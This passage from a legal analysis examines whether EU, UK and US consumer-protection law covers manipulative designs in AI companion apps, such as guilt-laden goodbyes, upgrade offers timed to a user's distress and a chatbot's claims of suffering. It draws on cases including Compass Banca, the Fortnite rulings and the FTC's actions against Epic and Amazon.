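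The Court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together was not in itself an act of pressure, even if the presentation created a bias. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) points out that the offer could still be misleading if its overall presentation deceived people. Once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, it may order a cooling-off period unless a less burdensome measure would work equally well, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025).

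The ruling lets a regulator acting against a companion app rely on biases that ordinary adults share, and De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes would be useful evidence of them. But the regulator would have to tie such results to a particular app and a particular decision. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the threshold rather high and note that the Court did not take up the idea of vulnerability as a universal condition. They also expect national courts to differ over what counts as duly established.

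### When influence becomes undue

The Wind Tre case of 2018 concerned SIM cards that phone companies sold with paid services already switched on. Agence Europe's *Selling SIM cards containing pre-activated chargeable services* reports that the Court held this to be an aggressive practice if the buyer had not been told. People who don't know that a service is running, or that it costs money, have not chosen it. The ruling would help a user whose AI companion started charging for voice calls without telling them, but it does little for someone who understands the price and pays because of grief.

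Orange Polska, decided in 2019, is a closer case. Customers of the Polish phone company had to decide whether to sign a contract while the courier who had brought it waited. The Court held that this practice is not always aggressive, but Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* notes that it may be, depending on the circumstances. It becomes aggressive when further conduct puts pressure on the customer, for example by making them uncomfortable or confusing their thinking about the decision.

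In one of the Court's examples, a courier tells the customer that refusing or delaying could get the courier a bad evaluation from his employer. The customer loses nothing by refusing, so the pressure comes entirely from concern for someone else, as it does in practices (a) and (c). A company could reply that the courier was a real person with a real job, whereas everyone knows that a chatbot is software. That is a fair answer to an objection about deception but a weaker answer to one about pressure, because people in Chen and Hiniker's interviews were moved by characters they knew were artificial.

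The maker of a companion app is also plausibly in a "position of power" over the user. It controls the character's words, memory and continued existence, and the user cannot take the character to a competitor. The Court has not ruled that emotional attachment creates such a position, but the definition is not limited to economic or physical power.

### Does loneliness count as vulnerability?

Article 5(3) replaces the average consumer with the average member of a vulnerable group if three conditions are met. The practice must be likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group. The members of that group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". And the trader must reasonably have been able to foresee this. Even if all three are met, the authority must still show that the practice is misleading,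 aggressive or contrary to professional diligence.

Neither loneliness nor grief falls under age or, in the ordinary sense, infirmity, though a bereaved person may develop depression, which would qualify. Credulity is a more promising category because the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive treats it as a neutral term covering people who are for any reason particularly open to influence by a specific practice. The guidance adds that any consumer could belong to such a group, and that vulnerability is not limited to the characteristics listed in Article 5(3) and can depend on context.

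The Directive's preamble gives some support to this reading because it introduces the three grounds with "such as", which suggests examples rather than a closed list. But Article 5(3) doesn't include those words, a preamble can't override an article, and the Commission's guidance doesn't bind courts. In a report on companion chatbots, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argue that much of the industry's marketing targets loneliness and the wish to be heard, and apply Article 5(3) on that basis. They don't explain which of the three grounds loneliness would come under, and a defence lawyer would challenge that omission first.

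The "clearly identifiable" requirement is also hard to apply to lonely people, because they have little in common that an outsider could see, though a companion app's own records may pick them out precisely. Under the guidance, where a trader heavily personalises its persuasion, a court can judge the practice from the viewpoint of the single person it targeted. That approach would suit the example app's user well, but it is far from the Directive's wording, which refers to groups and their average members.

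Two other routes do not depend on the listed grounds. Under Article 5(2), a practice directed to a particular group is judged by its effect on the group's average member, whatever the members have in common. An app that advertises itself as a cure for lonely evenings is directed to lonely people. An offer that an app makes only to people who write that they are distressed is arguably also directed to a group, because the app's software selects them. The second route is the misfortune factor in Article 9, which concerns one consumer's circumstances and requires no group. A court would have to reconcile it with the average consumer in Article 8. The sensible way to do so is to imagine a reasonably careful person who has suffered the same misfortune, such as a recent bereavement, since otherwise the factor would have almost no effect.

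An authority may not need to rely on Article 5(3), which protects vulnerable groups. If a design works on ordinary adults, as a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the effect is not confined to a vulnerable group and the average-consumer test is the right one. Article 5(3) matters most for designs that have little effect on most people, and these may well include appeals to guilt.

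### Is staying in a conversation a transactional decision?

Every test except the blacklist requires a transactional decision. The Directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right over it, including a decision not to act. This definition clearly covers renewing a subscription, buying a virtual gift and abandoning a plan to cancel, but it does not mention chatting for another minute.

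The Court of Justice has read the definition of a "transactional decision" broadly. In Trento Sviluppo (2013), it held that the definition covers a decision to enter a shop, because that decision is directly related to the decision to buy. The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and includes viewing advertising, clicking on a link and continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. If courts follow the guidance, a user's decision to stay in an app because of a goodbye message would also qualify.

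The rules might not cover these designs. A subscriber who chats for two more minutes has already paid and may never buy anything else, unlike someone who enters a shop and may be about to buy something. The case for applying the rules is therefore strongest where extra time earns the company money. A user who stays in an app that shows advertisements is, in effect, deciding to keep exchanging attention for the service. With a flat subscription and no extras, the company's best defence is that it earned nothing from the additional time. An authority could answer that a clingy farewell is meant to secure next year's renewal, but it would need evidence about renewals, which no published experiment provides.

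### The Fortnite decision

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) has already used the Directive against the design of a digital product, in a case about children. The product was Fortnite, a free game whose maker, Epic Games, earns money from cosmetic items such as outfits for players' characters. In December 2023, ACM's *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) found that Epic had committed three violations of the Dutch law implementing the Directive between December 2020 and December 2021.

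Two of Epic's violations were on the blacklist. Epic displayed 24-hour countdown timers beside sets of items, but half of the 60 sets that officials recorded stayed on sale after their timers ran out. The 14 sets they followed closely were available for 15 days on average. Epic also used advertisements that directly told children to buy. The third violation, which fell under the general clause, is more relevant here. The shop changed its stock every day, displayed a countdown timer, put unexplained rarity labels on items and gave no hint of which would return. The ACM considered that it could condemn this combination without finding a blacklisted practice in it, reasoning that a professional trader does not abuse known pitfalls in consumer behaviour.

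To judge the game from a child's point of view, the ACM first had to show that Epic could foresee that the game would attract children. It cited the cartoon style, the licensed toys and school supplies, the age rating of 12 and a survey in which 27% of Dutch children had played the game. Epic objected that it aimed at an older audience and that nobody had exact figures for Dutch children. The ACM answered that Epic had built parental controls, so it must have known that children were playing. A companion app's crisis messages and stored memories could likewise be evidence that its maker can foresee vulnerable users. For example, a company that programs its character to respond gently to bereavement can foresee that bereaved people will use it.

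The evidence that the shop changed behaviour was mixed. It included correlational studies, an unpublished working paper and a student thesis based on players' online comments. The ACM conceded several of Epic's criticisms of this evidence but maintained that, taken together, it made the effect plausible. On January 14, 2026, the District Court of Rotterdam agreed. According to the law blog post *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026), the court held that the ACM did not have to prove that the design had influenced children, only to show that such an effect was sufficiently plausible. The court noted research in which 37% of the children who played made in-game purchases, and significant numbers of those children regretted them.

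This standard looks easier to meet than the one in Compass Banca. The two can be reconciled, because the Directive prohibits practices that are *likely* to distort behaviour, and an authority can show this likelihood without linking any particular sale to the practice. Still, a court in another country might require more evidence. If other courts adopt the Rotterdam standard, the randomised experiments on goodbye messages would be better evidence of cause and effect than much of what the ACM relied on, though they measured time and the Fortnite case concerned purchases.

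The penalties were modest. The ACM fined Epic a total of €1,125,000 for two violations and issued a binding instruction to stop the third. The ACM's account of the judgment, *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026), records that Epic did not contest the finding on misleading timers or the size of the fines, and that it had changed the game to comply. Epic could still appeal to the highest Dutch court for such cases.

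The Fortnite decision also weakens a conclusion drawn by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, that the Directive does not cover architectural and design practices, because it applied the Directive's general clause to such practices. The same reasoning is untested for adults whose weakness is loneliness. A court might not accept it for them, since age is on the Directive's list and the law has always treated children as a special case.

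### The example app under EU law

Practice (b), offering a paid upgrade when the user is distressed, is the most open of the four to legal challenge. A purchase is clearly a transactional decision, and the misfortune factor in Article 9 fits the situation almost exactly, because the company has recorded a bereavement that could impair the user's judgement and uses it to influence a sale. The Commission's guidance gives a similar example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life and times emotional advertising accordingly.

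Pressure is the hardest element of undue influence to prove against these designs. Exploiting a consumer's misfortune is a factor in deciding whether a trader has used undue influence, but it is not an offence in itself. In Compass Banca, the Italian authority stressed that people applying for loans tend to need money quickly, yet the Court declined to find that the simultaneous offer was in itself pressure. A plain "upgrade" button shown at a well-chosen moment might therefore be allowed. A character that says it could comfort the user properly if only they could speak aloud would be harder to defend, because the user's confidant is then delivering the company's sales pitch.

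Article 9 requires that the company was "aware" of the misfortune, which the company might also deny because no employee read the chat. This defence seems weak if the company set distress as the trigger for the offer. It is stronger if a model learned from sales data that sad people buy and nobody noticed. Even then, an authority could rely on the general clause, for which foreseeability is enough, and under Article 11 it can obtain an order to stop a practice without proving intention or negligence. A sensible order might require a delay between a distressed message and any offer, similar to the cooling-off period in the Italian case.

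Practice (a), the guilt-laden goodbye, is open to challenge because it puts pressure on users just as they are trying to leave. Article 9 makes timing and persistence relevant, and the pressure is analogous to the courier's in Orange Polska. But a regulator would face the problems that staying may not count as a transactional decision and that the effect may be too small. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a plea kept people for less than half a minute longer, and they could close the app whenever they liked. It is hard to call this a significant impairment of freedom, at least for people new to the character.

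Both problems are smaller if the same plea appears when a user tries to cancel the subscription or delete the account. That is clearly a transactional decision, and Article 9 specifically mentions disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. A prudent regulator would probably start with those messages and leave the ones sent at everyday goodbyes for a second case.

Practice (c), the chatbot's claim to suffer, can be challenged as false information about the product's nature. Article 6 covers untrue information as well as deceptive presentation, so it arguably applies even to users who know the claim is false but are moved to pay. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC make a related case against advertising that gives companions human characteristics, citing Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive". Article 12 also makes the claim easier to challenge. An authority can be empowered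 to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader has none, and few companies would want to submit evidence that their chatbot suffers.

The company would reply that the line is fiction. The Directive allows exaggeration and statements not meant to be taken literally, and an average consumer who has chosen a character's hair colour knows that the character is invented. This defence is stronger for a role-play app than for one that encourages users to regard the character as a real partner. The claim must also affect a decision about the product. Evidence of that effect will be weak if the character mentions its suffering only in passing, but much stronger if it does so in the week before renewal.

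Practice (d), which moves a familiar personality behind a higher price, presents the opposite difficulty. The user's decision to pay is clearly transactional, but the unfairness is debatable because companies may charge more for better products and customers may refuse. The best argument is that the company misled users at the start by selling a lasting companion for $70 a year while planning to charge extra once they were attached. That would be an omission of material information about price and main characteristics. Proving it would require evidence of the company's plans, most likely from internal documents.

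Without such a plan, an authority would have to argue that threatening to withdraw the character is itself undue influence. That argument is possible but bold, since it could make any price rise on a well-loved product an aggressive practice. Contract law may serve the user better if the change comes in the middle of a paid year. Under a separate 2019 EU directive on digital content, a supplier may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason and the change costs the consumer nothing extra. If the change makes the service significantly worse, the consumer can generally end the contract, though that is a poor remedy for someone who wants the old companion back.

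Advertising placed in intimate conversation is fairly easy to challenge, since Article 7 already treats a hidden commercial purpose as a misleading omission if it is likely to affect a decision. Figueroa wants an outright ban on undisclosed promotion in such conversations, so that authorities would not have to show this likely effect. Constant agreement with the user is the hardest design to challenge. It involves no false claim about the product and no pressure, and a user who enjoys it would be surprised to hear that it was unfair. An authority could rely only on the general clause, and would first have to show what diligence requires of a chatbot that people like because it takes their side.

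### What British law adds

The UK took its rules from the same Directive while it was an EU member. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced them in April 2025 but kept their structure, with a blacklist of banned practices and general bans on misleading practices, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence. Compass Banca does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

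The new Act describes vulnerability more broadly. Consumers may be vulnerable because of, among other things, their age, physical or mental health, credulity or circumstances. Recent bereavement and living in isolation are both circumstances on any ordinary reading, so a British regulator could avoid arguing that loneliness is a form of credulity. The trader must still have been reasonably able to foresee the vulnerability, and the example app's own records would be strong evidence of that.

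This matters most for practices (a) and (c). The regulator could judge guilt and pleas by their effect on an average lonely or bereaved user instead of an average adult, and such a user may find them much harder to resist. It would need evidence of that, and no experiment has yet tested these messages on bereaved people. For (b), the wider wording mostly confirms a case that was already good. It does little for (d), where the dispute is whether the price change was unfair at all. It also leaves open whether staying in a conversation counts as a transactional decision, since the British definition also lists buying, keeping and disposing of a product and exercising contractual rights, but not time spent using the product.

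In the UK, enforcement has changed more than the wording of the law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court to establish that a company had breached consumer law. It can now decide this itself, order the company to compensate customers, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU countries must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned, but only for certain cross-border infringements that their authorities tackle together. The CMA opened its first cases under the new powers in November 2025, against eight companies, over practices such as hidden fees and misleading countdown timers.

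A fine of a tenth of turnover would seriously threaten some companies, but others could absorb it. If Character.AI had kept up its peak monthly revenue for a whole year, its maximum fine would have been about $6.4 million, slightly less than it spent on computing in an average month of 2026. An order to remove a profitable design, or to repay the customers it influenced, could cost such a company more than the fine.

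## Do US rules on unfair and deceptive practices cover these designs?

US federal law covers these designs best when a company misleads users about its chatbot or charges them without proper consent. It is weaker than European law against a company that is open about its prices but times its offers for when users are emotionally vulnerable. The European test is whether a practice is likely to change consumers' decisions. To call a practice unfair, a US authority has to show substantial injury, and there is less evidence that these designs cause such injury than that they influence decisions.

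The main federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and consumers can't sue under it. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and the FTC needs to prove only one. Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes deception as a shortcut in which the FTC doesn't have to weigh benefits, because a falsehood that affects people's choices almost never has any.

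### Deception and the group a company targets

Under a policy statement the FTC still uses (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material. A practice is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

"Conduct regarding a product" is broader than the EU's "transactional decision". Someone who stays in a chat because the character claims to be suffering has changed their conduct regarding the product, whether or not they buy anything else. Whether staying in a conversation counts is therefore a much smaller problem in an American deception case than under EU law.

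If a company aims a practice at a particular audience, the FTC judges it by its effect on an ordinary member of that audience. For example, terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims from a company selling them a cure. The principle can also help sellers, since the FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The FTC lists children, the elderly and the terminally ill only as examples, so it would not have to argue that loneliness is a form of credulity. It would judge an app that advertises itself to lonely people by the app's effect on a reasonable lonely person.

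This principle is harder to apply to a general assistant because its maker advertises to everyone. But it also covers a practice that mainly *affects* one group, so it would probably cover an offer shown only to users who write that they are distressed.

One passage in the statement gives companion apps more leeway than it should. The FTC is slower to bring deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat business and have little reason to lie. This reasoning assumes that customers come back because they are satisfied. A companion app's customers may renew because leaving would hurt, so a high renewal rate is poor evidence that the seller is honest.

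### Unfairness and the "national nanny"

The FTC once defined unfairness much more loosely. In 1964 it listed three considerations: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. The Supreme Court cited the list with apparent approval in 1972, and the FTC then claimed that any one of the three was enough. On that reading, it could have condemned the example app simply because preying on a bereaved person is immoral.

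In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children, including ads for sugary food. A Washington Post editorial mocked the plan for turning the agency into "a great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026). According to Beales, Congress responded by withholding funding, which closed the FTC for several days, and did not formally reauthorise the agency for 14 years.

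In the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, Congress also barred the FTC from making any rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or a substantially similar one, on the ground that such advertising is unfair. This ban is still in force, and it could block a general rule against advertising companion apps to children. It would not block a case against a single company, a rule based on deception, or a rule about what a chatbot does once someone is using it. Congress also stopped the agency from spending money on any new rule that treated advertising as unfair, but that limit covered only fiscal years 1980 to 1982 and has expired.

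In December 1980 the FTC published a policy statement that made consumer injury the main test of unfairness and dropped immorality as a separate ground. Congress wrote a version of this test into law in 1994. The FTC can now call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. The wrongness of exploiting grief can therefore support a case, but the FTC must still prove actual or likely injury.

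### Injury, avoidance and benefits

The FTC does not normally treat distress as a substantial injury, and wrote in its policy statement on unfairness that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair" (FTC, 1980). The typical injury is a loss of money, and a risk to health or safety can also count. In a footnote, the FTC added that it might also consider emotional effects in an extreme case where someone can clearly demonstrate a tangible injury. It compared this with the federal ban on harassing late-night phone calls by debt collectors. An AI companion that sends jealous messages at midnight is somewhat similar, though its user can turn off notifications.

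A regulator would do better to look for lost money or a danger to health. Small losses are enough if many people suffer them, and a significant risk of concrete harm, such as self-harm, is also enough. A case based on loneliness would be harder to make. The trial that blocked people's access to AI assistants found only a small effect, and attachment could not explain it for most participants. Beales argues that the FTC should not act when the existence of an injury is in dispute, and the research on heavy chatbot use is a fair example.

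Rare but severe harm may be a better basis for an unfairness claim than an increase in average loneliness. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel from the tank. The accident rate was below one in 100,000, but the FTC still held that the company's failure to warn was unfair, because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost little, and users had no other way to learn of the danger. The same reasoning could apply to a companion app whose design led a very small number of users to harm themselves. The FTC would first have to prove that the design caused the harm, which is much harder when the alleged cause is a conversation rather than burning fuel.

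A company would argue that a dependent user can reasonably avoid the injury because closing an app takes one tap. Beales supports this kind of answer, arguing that the FTC should respect the choices of people who could have chosen differently, even about fast food or fast cars. But the FTC's statement is directed at sellers who create or take advantage of an obstacle to free decisions. One of its examples is a company that took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy services or parts. Another is a dance studio, Arthur Murray, whose teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract.

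The most relevant example is undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", which the FTC illustrates with fraudulent cures promoted to seriously ill cancer patients. The wording seems to fit grieving users, but the FTC says in a footnote that undue influence is hard to define, that the cancer case mainly involved deception, and that it will act only against substantial, "coercive-like" practices that cause significant injury.

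The best argument for the user is that the company created the obstacle. People who install a companion app can't easily foresee that leaving it will become unbearable, and by the time they know, the harm may have begun. The FTC also accepts that some ways of avoiding harm are too expensive to be practical. It was writing about hiring experts and bringing lawsuits, so a court would have to accept that emotional distress can also make leaving impractical. Records of users who repeatedly tried to leave and failed would support this argument. If users stayed because they liked the app, Beales's argument is stronger.

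The FTC must also consider the comfort other users receive, but only to the extent that it comes from the practice in question. An app can offer comfort without trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, as Flourish does. The benefits and harms are much more closely balanced for warmth and constant agreement, because the feature that comforts one person may make another dependent. The FTC would also have to count the burdens of a remedy, including any loss of innovation.

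### Epic Games and Amazon

The test is much easier to meet when customers have paid for something they did not want, as they had in the FTC's two best-known cases on manipulative design.

The first concerned Fortnite, though not the same features that the Dutch authority pursued. In December 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic's confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to buy items by accident. A single press could trigger a charge when a player was only waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without a parent's consent. Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, so they lost everything they had bought. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, about 200 times the Dutch fine, and to stop charging players without their clear consent. It paid a further $275 million in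 a separate case about children's privacy.

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. To cancel online, a subscriber had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, days after the trial began, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

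These cases show that the FTC will treat the arrangement of buttons and pages as a violation even if every sentence on the screen is true, and that it can do so without proving that any customer was vulnerable. They are weaker as legal precedents because both ended in settlements, and no court decided that Epic's buttons were unfair. But the judge in the Amazon case ruled before trial that the company had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. That law requires companies selling online subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

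Both cases were about financial harm, partly because it fits the unfairness test well. An unwanted charge shows up on a bank statement, customers can't avoid it if they don't know they are approving it, and it has no obvious benefit for anyone except the seller. Wasted evenings and low mood are much harder to prove or to value in dollars.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. The U.S. Code allows civil penalties mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, and it treats a breach of the 2010 subscription law as a breach of a rule. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the FTC couldn't use a provision it had long relied on to obtain refunds directly in court. LexBlog reports that an appeals court vacated one monetary award that June as a result. The FTC can still seek refunds by slower routes, but a case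 about emotional dependence alone might end with an order to stop and no payment.

### Undisclosed objectives

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, could help with designs that involve no unwanted charge. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output away from what they reasonably expect. The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The proposal is mainly about politics. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) described the problem as the pursuit of undisclosed ideological objectives and criticised Colorado's AI law for encouraging it.

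The reasoning in the FTC's proposed policy statement applies beyond its immediate target. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* summarises it as covering companies that steer a system away from objectives that users set or reasonably expect. A user who confides in an AI companion about a death probably expects it to try to comfort them. A company that has trained the companion to prolong conversations or sell upgrades is pursuing an objective the user does not expect and might object to. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects to several elements of the proposal but supports part of this argument, agreeing that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it materially different objectives.

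The theory has a serious weakness as protection for dependent users, because under the proposal a company may be able to avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully. A companion app could disclose that its characters are designed to be engaging, and a lonely user might believe this and keep using the app just as much. Disclosure would help most with hidden sales motives, since people discount advice from someone they know is selling something.

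The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and violates free speech. It is also unclear how far the FTC would use such a theory against AI companies. The agency opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, but Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that it appears to have largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products are capable of. The FTC also reopened and set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that it had accused of generating detailed false reviews.

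### The example app under US law

Practice (c), the product's claim that it suffers when left alone, is the easiest to challenge because it is an express statement about what the product is. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. The company would argue that the line is fiction and that no reasonable person believes it. FTC policy gives this argument some support. For example, a baker is not liable if some people mistakenly think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also usually ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it did not excuse a company for calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle".

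It is debatable whether believing that a chatbot has feelings is as eccentric as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, particularly after weeks of affectionate conversation. In the British trial, repeated use of the warm models made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, so an internal message saying that the line works because users feel responsible for the character would be strong evidence. A routine notice that characters are artificial may not protect the company, because the FTC's position is that pro forma disclaimers do not always cure a misleading message. But a user who knows the claim is false and is moved anyway has not been misled, so US law on deception does not protect that person, though European law on aggressive practices might.

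Practice (b), the paid upgrade offered in distress, is the most open to challenge in Europe but harder to challenge in the United States. If the price is clear and the voice calls work as described, the offer is not deceptive. Under the unfairness test, the company would argue that the user received what they paid for and could have said no. The FTC would need evidence that users in this position regret their purchases, or that the character pressured them so much that the sale looks coerced.

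A deception case is more promising if the character makes the offer. The FTC has found deception where a sales representative misrepresented the purpose of the first contact with a customer. A character that suggests a call "because I'm worried about you" similarly misrepresents its purpose if the software made the suggestion because distressed people tend to buy. DiPaola and Calo cite the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who imagined a robot vacuum cleaner that acts sad to sell its owner a software upgrade. Hartzog argues that exploiting people's social reliance on products may be unfair or deceptive. This argument probably wouldn't apply to a plain "upgrade" button, however well the company timed it, because the button makes no claim about anyone's motives.

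Whether the rules cover practice (a), the guilt-laden goodbye, depends on whether the user is leaving a chat or canceling a paid subscription. At the end of an ordinary chat, "You're going already?" is not a factual claim, and less than half a minute of extra conversation is hardly a substantial injury. The FTC could argue that small harms to millions of people add up, but it would have to put a value on the time. If the same messages appear when someone tries to cancel a paid subscription, the 2010 subscription law applies, and the Amazon case is a useful comparison. A character that pleads through several screens obstructs cancellation just as a series of retention offers does. This argument doesn't apply to people who subscribe through Apple's or Google's app store, because they cancel in the store's own settings, where the character can't interrupt them.

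Practice (d) makes a familiar personality available only at a higher price. Beales explains that high prices are not unfair, partly because they encourage competitors to enter the market. That reasoning applies poorly to companions because competitors can't sell the character the user is attached to. Even so, this weakness in the argument does not make a price increase unlawful.

The best precedent against (d) is the FTC's case against Orkin, a pest control company that had sold lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 Orkin raised the fee on 207,000 of these contracts, although the contracts did not allow it. The increase cost each customer only about $7 a year but brought in more than $7.5 million. The FTC ruled in 1986 that this was unfair, even though Orkin had not deceived anyone when it signed the contracts. If the example app had promised to keep the personality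 available for $70 a year, the case would be a close match. If its terms allowed changes with notice, the FTC would probably have to prove that the company had planned the increase from the start and concealed it, which would require the same internal documents a European regulator would need.

### What state law adds

Each state has its own consumer protection statute. Unlike Section 5, most of these statutes let consumers sue, and state attorneys general can enforce them without waiting for the FTC. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general are already using these older laws against AI products, with Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a leading example.

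Some states also kept the broader idea of unfairness that the FTC gave up. North Carolina copied the wording of Section 5 in 1969, but its courts have treated immoral or oppressive conduct as a ground for liability. Sawchak and Nelson (2012) wanted those courts to add the federal requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Without that requirement, a company can't defeat a dependent user's claim just by showing that the user was free to leave.

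Some state laws address exploitation more directly. In Texas, a practice is unconscionable if it takes advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". New York passed a law in December 2025 that lets its attorney general act against abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. Unlike the federal test, neither law requires proof that the benefits to other users do not outweigh the injury. A lawyer could argue that recent grief reduces a person's capacity, but would have to persuade a court that "capacity" covers a temporary state of mind.

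Several states increase penalties when the victim is older or disabled. In California, a court can add up to $2,500 for each violation against a person who is disabled or at least 65. Such people can also claim up to $5,000 extra in their own lawsuits if they have suffered substantial physical harm, emotional distress or economic damage. The FTC, by contrast, ordinarily doesn't count emotional distress. In Florida, the civil penalty for a wilful violation against an older or disabled person can reach $15,000. The example app's 45-year-old user would not be covered by these provisions unless grief had developed into a depression severe enough to count as a disability.

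Ordinary contract law can help people whom these categories miss. Courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one that gave the customer no meaningful choice and has terms that unreasonably favour the seller. A $70 subscription probably would not qualify, because the sum is modest and other apps exist. Someone who had spent thousands of dollars on virtual gifts would have a stronger case. But a successful claim normally releases only that customer from that contract, and many companies require individual disputes to go to private arbitration. Such claims would therefore do little to change a product's design.

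The closest historical parallel is another case about an Arthur Murray dance studio. In the early 1960s Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow in Florida with no family, bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. Her instructors kept telling her she was becoming a fine dancer, though by her account she could barely hear the beat. In 1968 a Florida appeals court allowed her to sue to cancel the contracts, reasoning that the studio knew far more about dancing than she did and had to tell her the whole truth once it chose to assess her. A companion app's user could make a similar argument about a character whose flattery led them to buy more. They would have to show that the praise was false and that it led to the sale, which is harder when the praise is for their conversation than for their dancing.

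## What would a duty of care like those in finance and gambling require?

A duty of care would require the maker of a companion app to look for signs that its product is harming users, act on them, and check whether the action helped. British financial firms and online gambling companies already have such duties. Neither set of rules covers companion apps, and there is less evidence that these duties reduce harm than their detail might suggest. But they address a weakness of unfair-practice law, under which an authority has to find a suspect practice and prove its case, often from documents that only the company holds. Under a duty of care, the company itself has to look for problems and keep the evidence.

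### Vulnerable customers in finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), also known as FG21/1, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances put them at unusual risk of harm, above all if a firm takes too little care. The FCA regards vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and groups the circumstances that increase it under four drivers:

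- health, such as a disability or mental illness
- life events, such as bereavement or job loss
- resilience, the ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks
- capability, which includes literacy, digital skills and confidence with money

The example app's user fits this definition because the list of life events includes bereavement. Loneliness is not among the FCA's examples, so a user who was isolated but not bereaved would have to qualify under low emotional resilience or the general definition.

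The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) found that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, met this definition because they had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. About 26% had low resilience, 20% had been through a negative life event in the past year, 17% had low capability and 9% were in poor health. Some people were in several of these groups. All of them are at higher risk of harm, though many will never experience it.

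A category that includes half the population is little help in deciding who should get special treatment. The FCA instead expects firms to plan for vulnerable customers in advance by considering them at every stage of product design, training staff to notice signs of vulnerability, recording customers' needs, and monitoring how these customers fare. Firms do not have to follow every recommendation, but they must meet the binding principles behind them.

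### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, financial firms have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, which protects all retail customers. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

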